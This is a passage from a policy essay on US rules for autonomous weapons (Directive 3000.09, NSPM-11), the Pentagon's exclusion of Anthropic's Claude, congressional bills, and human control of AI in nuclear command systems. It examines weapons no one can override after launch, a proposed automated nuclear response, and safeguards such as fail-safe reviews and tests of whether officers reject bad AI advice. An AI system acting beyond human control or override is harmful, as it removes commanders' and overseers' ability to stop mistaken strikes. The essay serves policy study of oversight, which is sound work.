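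The commander could settle the matter before launch by ordering the drones to return if the formation had scattered, or by allowing them to search within 2.5 kilometres for five minutes. In the second case, the commander would be using an autonomous weapon, which should already have passed the senior review. The danger is that an armed force approves the swarm as semi-autonomous and discovers only in battle that its software treats the formation as a description of what to look for. Just Security adds that if the drones' attack then violated the law of war, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original target was responsible.

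### The dispute over "appropriate" judgment

In a joint assessment of the 2023 directive, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic objected that the Pentagon had not explained what an appropriate level of human judgment was or who would decide. They also objected to the removal of the word "control" from several passages, including one in the 2012 directive about preventing "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties".

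A Pentagon official told civil society groups that the change was for technical accuracy, and that people had asked how "control" differed from "judgment". The 2023 directive still requires protection against outsiders who interfere with a weapon, so the deletion did little to weaken the rules on hacking. The larger disagreement is over whether the weapon's own users must keep control of it after launch, which neither version of the directive required in every case.

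Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic want a treaty that would ban both weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without "meaningful human control" and all autonomous weapons that target people. The directive allows both kinds if officials approve them. Horowitz likewise writes that it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon and that its drafters deliberately left out the words "human in the loop".

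For Horowitz, human judgment means an informed decision before the use of force. His example is the Phalanx, an automatic gun that has protected Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it but can switch it to automatic when too many missiles are arriving for a person to track. The human decisions are to authorise the gun's use and to switch it to automatic. He also imagines a future air-to-air missile that looks for its target with a camera and an image-recognition program. A commander authorises the attack and an operator launches the missile, after which nobody can overrule it. Radar-guided missiles already work in much the same way, he argues, and the United States has opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because many weapons in use today would not meet that standard.

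American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the standard was deliberately flexible because the right amount of human judgment varied with the weapon and its surroundings. A gun firing at missiles over open sea, for example, needs different rules from a robot tank in a town. Horowitz similarly writes that autonomy is easier to justify in a "cleaner" environment. He expects a robot tank would need close human oversight and a narrow mission.

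This is a good answer to anyone who wants a person to supervise every weapon constantly, but it is less convincing for weapons that search for long periods or over wide areas. When a missile searches a small part of the sky, little can change between the human decision and the explosion. If an aircraft searches for hours, the commander has approved a description of targets rather than the particular ones it finds. A president ordering a SIOP option would also have approved targets without examining each one, but planners had already identified them.

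A flexible standard also depends on the people who apply it. The Pentagon could make its standard easier to judge by publishing the longest search time and largest area it had approved for each broad type of weapon. Outsiders could then see whether it considered searches lasting minutes or days "appropriate", though Human Rights Watch would still object to the absence of bans.

### The June 2026 memorandum

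On 5 June 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and replaces a memorandum from Joe Biden's administration. It gives the secretary of defense, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon must then review the directive every year, although its ordinary rules allow up to ten years to update or cancel a directive.

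The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to watch how a system works and what results it produces, and to "take corrective action as needed". The definition does not specify who must be able to act or how soon.

Suppose a swarm attacks ten vehicles in two minutes, and after the third strike an officer sees that the vehicles are ambulances. If the officer can call off the remaining drones, the swarm is controllable. But a swarm that no one can override during the attack might also meet the definition of controllable if it sends back a report that engineers use to correct its software the next day. The updated directive could remove this ambiguity by requiring that corrective action be possible before the next strike.

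The memorandum may also affect planning software that the directive leaves out. The memorandum ordered a separate policy on the use of AI in national security systems within 90 days, and standard methods for testing AI within 120 days. Those rules could cover a program like Maven without anyone having to decide whether it is a weapon.

Jack Shanahan, the former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum emphasised "the right things about testing, steerability, and controllability". Horowitz saw more continuity than change and noted that the Pentagon had already announced an update to the directive. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the civil liberties group EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. NOTUS reported in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is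 Up For Debate* that Democrats in Congress feared the administration wanted to weaken safety procedures and human input.

The text of the update would show which of them was right about the directive. The Pentagon may have missed its deadline, or it may have issued the new version without publishing it. For now, the 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can examine, so they cannot know whether officials have changed the definition of a target group, extended the rules to planning software or dropped the senior review. Annual reviews could help the rules keep up with the technology, but they would also give each secretary of defense a regular chance to loosen the rules without asking Congress.

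### Anthropic and the power to refuse

NSPM-11 also limits the control that AI suppliers have over their systems. Government agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which the military depends. Companies also may not disable, degrade or materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

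The rule followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court's account. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, told the Pentagon to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The war with Iran, in which American forces used Claude through Maven, began on 28 February.

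On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that the use of Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the Pentagon's actions "unprecedented".

Directive 3000.09 helps explain why the words "any lawful use" mattered. Because the directive bans no class of autonomous weapon, a supplier that accepted those words could not rely on the directive to keep its model out of such weapons. The directive is also department policy, not a statute, so the Pentagon can rewrite it, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, without making the resulting use illegal. Anthropic's contract was therefore a separate limit that the Pentagon could not change alone.

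On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that it conflicts with a northern California federal court's ruling on a parallel designation. The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged from three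 earlier cases that it would probably agree. The September ruling stands until the court grants a rehearing.

The government has a serious argument. A supplier that can switch off a program during a battle, or alter it without warning, can change what the military is able to do, even though its staff are neither elected nor in the chain of command. In the always/never dilemma, the memorandum protects the "always". A commander who planned an attack around such a program would have good reason to want that protection.

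But the Pentagon could ban remote interference without also banning contractual limits. It could take a copy of a model that the company could not alter and still promise not to use it in autonomous weapons. Anthropic's contract limited what the Pentagon could do with Claude, and a court could have decided whether the Pentagon had complied. By demanding "any lawful use", the Pentagon removed a limit on its own choices as well as a possible source of interruption.

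The supplier may also be the first to discover a dangerous fault. Suppose an update causes a model to confuse two kinds of vehicle, and the company notices while testing another customer's system. Under the memorandum, the company may not disable the military version on its own and would have to tell the Pentagon and wait for permission to repair it. That keeps the decision with the government, which is the rule's purpose, but it protects people on the battlefield only if someone in the Pentagon receives the warning and acts quickly.

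### Congress and the Autonomous Warfare Command

Congress could give some of these rules the force of law. In June Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that people retain authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The Senate committee responsible for the bill approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association.

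The effect of any such law would depend on its wording. If it required only that a human hold ultimate authority, Horowitz's missile would already comply, because a commander authorises its use. A requirement that operators be able to intervene during every attack would rule that missile out, because nobody can overrule it after launch. A requirement for manual control could apply even to a ship's automatic gun, which might lose the speed that makes it useful if a person took over. Lawmakers could avoid some of these difficulties by requiring intervention only when a weapon searches for longer than a set time.

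The bill was not yet law in early December. The Senate committee's rules will bind the Pentagon only if the bill becomes law with those rules in it.

The Pentagon is preparing to use far more autonomous weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each of the armed services would set up its own component of the command.

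*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a planning memo dated 30 November, which Vincent obtained. The Pentagon intends to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems quickly, and to make fighting cheaper for the United States than for its enemies.

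A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress, and the planners were due to discuss its powers with Congress by the end of December. But their memo says that without legislation, the secretary of defense "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Congress could lose some influence over the command if it delays.

Larger numbers of weapons would make the senior review more important and harder to do well. If the new command regularly updated its drones' software or gave them new kinds of target, many of the changes could need new approval from the same few officials. Those officials could slow the updates, delegate more of the checking, or read each file more quickly. The planners' deadline for initial operations is ten months away, and the public still does not know which version of the directive the officials will apply.

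## Commitments to human control of nuclear weapons, 2022 to 2026

By May 2026 the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had all promised in some form that people would keep control of nuclear weapons. The narrowest promise covers only the decision to use them, while the widest also covers informing that decision, which ought to include warnings and lists of options. None of these promises is legally binding.

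### What governments have promised

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects most of the statements. The main ones are:

| Date | Who | Operative words | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Human control for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Political promise |
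| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political promise |
| December 2024 | US Congress, section 1638 of the annual defence act | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the president's nuclear decisions | US law, worded as a statement of policy |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly, resolution 80/23 | Demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems | Not binding on states |
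| Spring 2026 | Russia | "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons" | Political promise |
| May 2026 | United States | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Political promise |

A president could keep Biden and Xi's promise and still rely entirely on software for the warning of an attack and the list of options. The 2022 paper goes further because it also covers actions "critical" to "informing" a decision, but each government can decide for itself which actions are critical. Biden's Nuclear Posture Review, published two months later, also covered decisions to "terminate" nuclear use.

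The Trump administration kept both ideas in 2026 but changed the wording. It dropped "all actions critical" and promised a human in the loop "in all cases". The older wording requires a person for each critical action. One person somewhere between the sensors and the president might satisfy the newer wording, though officials may not have intended to change the meaning. The phrase "in the loop" does not settle how many actions need a person. The Pentagon defined it in 2012 for weapons that need an operator to select and authorise specific targets, so the definition does not cover an officer who reads a warning on a screen.

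Russia was the last of the five to make such a statement. It told the United Nations, in comments after a December 2024 resolution on military AI, that human control of weapons with AI was an important constraint, but it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they had no clear legal definition. Its 2026 report to a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, was more specific. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a commentary on that report, quotes its statement that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons and that human involvement remains "an absolute constant". The commentator knew of no earlier Russian statement like it.

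India said in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control, and Pakistan has endorsed the principle. The Arms Control Association lists no statement by Israel or North Korea. A 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul adopted wording similar to that of the 2022 paper, but according to AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024), the text was not binding and China did not sign it.

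### The United Nations vote

Mexico drafted the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies "affirming and operationalizing" human control, and to voluntarily tell other countries how they carry out those policies. It also warns of "shortened action and response windows", a danger the promises in the table do not mention.

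The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed it or abstained, so China must have abstained.

The United States, Britain and France had already promised human control when they voted against a resolution demanding it. Russia made its promise only the following spring. The three countries may have opposed the resolution because it covers whole command systems, whereas their 2022 promise covers only actions critical to decisions on nuclear use. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States explained its vote against a broader resolution on military AI by warning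 of "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. The United States may have had the same objection to the nuclear resolution, but its explanation did not mention that resolution.

Some governments that did not vote against the text also had doubts about it. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland said it had voted in favour but thought the text neglected what was particular about human control of nuclear weapons. It also thought one passage might overstate the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Egypt, which voted in favour, regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition and that the nuclear powers "still elected to turn their back".

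### The case for an automated American response

In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed almost the opposite of these promises in *War on the Rocks*. They argued that faster and stealthier Russian and Chinese missiles were shortening the time between detection and impact, so a president might die or run out of time before giving an order, and an enemy who expected this might be tempted to attack. They concluded that the United States might need an AI system that could detect an attack, choose among responses leaders had set in advance, and direct the forces itself.

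A serious argument for the proposal is that deterrence depends on an enemy believing that retaliation will follow, and killing a few leaders would gain the enemy nothing if retaliation no longer depended on them. A defender could also argue that people would still be in control, because a president would have chosen the responses beforehand. Eisenhower and Johnson relied on similar reasoning when they gave commanders advance permission to fire, but those commanders could assess the situation and decide that the permission did not apply.

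Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, publicly rejected the idea the following month. He strongly supported military AI but made an exception for nuclear command and control.

Whether speed would help depends on when the system would fire. If it waited for nuclear explosions, as the Soviet Perimeter system did, the country could take hours to retaliate with its submarines, and would mainly need surviving leaders and communications. Spending on those would address much of Lowther and McGiffin's concern without automating the decision to fire. If the system fired on warning, it would have to recognize every false alarm. American officers held 78 conferences in 1979 to evaluate possible missile attacks. If an automated system judged 78 false signals a year and mistook one in 10,000 for an attack, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over 50 years would be about 32 percent.

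Engineers would also struggle to show that the error rate was that low. They have records of false alarms and missile tests, but none of a large nuclear attack, so they would have to train and test the system on imagined attacks.

### What a rule on the final decision leaves out

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would turn part of the American promise into a legal ban. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would bar the use of autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Ed Markey and three members of the House, one of them a Republican, sought such a ban in 2023. If the clause became law, it would bind the Pentagon more tightly than section 1638, which only says what AI "should not" compromise. It would probably also rule out Lowther and McGiffin's system.

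Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill on 2 June 2026 that would also ban the use of AI for targeting nuclear weapons. The committee left that ban out. The table shows what each prohibition would probably cover.

| Step | What AI might do | Launch clause | Targeting ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Label an object as a missile | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Assessment | Estimate whether an attack is real | Not covered | Probably not covered |
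| Building options | Choose targets and match weapons to them | Not covered | Covered |
| Presenting options | Rank them for the president | Not covered | Unclear |
| Setting the time | Calculate the deadline for an order | Not covered | Not covered |
| Decision | Order the launch | Covered | Outside its subject |

Suppose that one program reports 40 incoming missiles, a second rates the report as 95 percent certain, and a third recommends the largest of three attacks. After the briefing, the president has two minutes to decide, accepts the recommendation and gives the order. The launch clause would permit this because a person made the final decision. If the targeting ban also applied, people would have drawn up the three options, but the president would still have acted on a false warning if the first program was wrong.

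The clause would still prevent the most dangerous arrangement, and it is clear enough for Congress and the military to apply. A rule requiring human control over every earlier step would be harder to write because warning radars already partly automate detection and tracking. The committee's wider rules on military AI would require human supervision, a way to intervene, and records of how a system selected targets. They would also create a central store of reports on failures and near misses. These provisions could help with the earlier steps if the bill becomes law and applies them to NC3 software.

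One drawback of the targeting ban is that it would stop software from drafting plans for smaller attacks during a crisis. The Pentagon still wants such options. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), published by Perry World House, quotes the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, on the need for "rationally employable, limited options". Congress could reduce this drawback by letting software check a plan for errors, such as warheads that would arrive too close together, while requiring people to choose the targets.

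### Where AI stands in nuclear command systems

Public evidence of AI in nuclear command, control and communications is strongest for early warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) distinguishes the semi-automated technology that American early-warning systems already use from newer AI. People still interpret the data and assess the threat. In 2024 the American arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. To separate probable missiles from other objects, the software looks at how fast and how high each one is flying and what shape it has. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and look for connections that analysts might miss.

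Other uses of AI have only been proposed. It might compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or detect unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor. Detecting such readings might have exposed the faulty chip that caused the false alarms of June 1980.

Strategic Command describes its use of AI in broad terms. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the current commander as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". The commander mentioned analysing large amounts of data. The quotation does not establish that AI helps choose nuclear targets or advises the president. Strategic Command also does much ordinary analysis and staff work, and the commander may have been referring to that.

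The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls AI's potential role in nuclear operations "an emerging reality". It cites intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support, but many of its examples come from conventional wars. Scharre and Depp think the Pentagon gives nuclear uses of AI a low priority, but they also note that it is adopting AI for planning and intelligence analysis generally. Both views could be right, because a program bought for conventional war could influence a nuclear decision without anyone installing it in NC3. For example, it might misidentify a conventional exercise as preparation for an attack, and officers might then pass that assessment to the president.

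Less is known about other countries. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a study of the five NPT nuclear powers, found that all of them saw value in AI for early detection, situational awareness and decision support. All five also accepted the idea of a human in the loop, but it was unclear how far they agreed on what this meant.

### Safeguards for the earlier steps

A fail-safe review is an independent, regular examination of how nuclear weapons and their command systems might lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) explains that the aim is to keep a component's failure from causing such use. Reviewers could put corrupted data into a copy of the warning system, disconnect a radar, or give two command posts different reports. They would then check whether officers could see the fault and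 whether any forces moved closer to launch. A lost connection, for instance, should appear on the screen as missing data, not as a report of zero missiles.

AI makes such reviews harder. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reviewers could previously assume that systems mostly behaved as designed and that engineers could test them adequately. A machine-learning program may behave differently after an update or when it receives unfamiliar data, so reviewers would have to repeat at least some tests after each change. The European Leadership Network (2024) also recommends asking how each review used the findings of the last one, and building backup systems in case AI malfunctions.

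Backups help only if they are independent. If a satellite system and a radar each produce a false alarm on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons, both will do so on the same day about once in a million days. If one AI program processes both sets of data and falsely reports an attack from both on one day in 10,000, officers will see two apparently matching warnings about 100 times as often as they would from unrelated errors. They therefore need a separate line from each sensor that bypasses the program, and enough practice to read the original data.

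Governments could also list what AI may and may not do. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, reports that states broadly agree on human control but have yet to define which actions must stay under human oversight. One rule would let software question a warning but not raise the alert level. Even this has a risk, because software that wrongly filtered out a real missile could hide an attack. Officers should be able to see what the software filtered out and why.

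Exercises could show whether people can reject bad advice from a machine. The advice should be right in some exercises and wrong in others, because officers who know it is always wrong will learn to refuse it every time. Examiners would count both the false warnings that officers accepted and the real ones that they dismissed. A few successes would prove little, since a team that accepts one false warning in seven would still reject ten in a row about a fifth of the time. The officials who brief the president, and ideally the president, would have to take part. Carter's staff found in 1977 that the exercises Nixon had ordered for presidents had never taken place.

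Longer decision time would make all the other safeguards more useful, and AI could provide some of it. In the rough timetable for a Soviet attack in 1979, officers took six minutes to assess the warning and left the president two. If software had cut the assessment to two minutes, the president would have had six. But commanders could use the saved minutes for other purposes, as they apparently did with much of the time that Maven saved in Iran. A president could prevent this by setting a minimum time for deliberation, or by ordering forces not to depend on launch before impact. The second would give more time, but the country might lose some land-based missiles.

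### The difficulty of verification

A government could adopt all these safeguards and still be unable to prove it to an enemy. Satellites that can count missile silos cannot show whether an officer or a program assessed a warning. Inspectors would need access to some of a country's most secret computers, and what they learned might help an enemy attack those computers. Even a successful inspection would cover only the software installed that day, which the government could change a week later.

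According to the European Leadership Network (2025), the nuclear powers seem to agree that people must make the final decision, but they envisage several ways for AI to support human decision-makers. Two countries could therefore keep the same promise with very different systems. The Arms Control Association reports that the major nuclear powers have not agreed on limits on AI in nuclear operations and are not discussing how to put the principle into practice.

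Perry World House thinks returning to the superpowers' old treaties is unlikely to work with three major nuclear rivals. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, and that year's NPT conference ended without an agreed document. Perry World House still expects AI to offer better chances for cooperation than many other nuclear subjects, partly because governments already worry about AI safety.

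They could start with information that reveals little about their weapons. They could exchange definitions of human control, publish a list of prohibited functions, or describe how they conduct fail-safe reviews without releasing the results. These steps would not prove compliance, but they would expose disagreements about what the promises mean. Each country also has its own reasons to keep many of these safeguards, since attacking because of a false alarm would probably bring retaliation on its own cities.

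Russia states in its NPT report that more transparency does not automatically reduce strategic risks and could increase them. On 4 December 2026, at a UN conference, the 75 parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons again called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. According to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.
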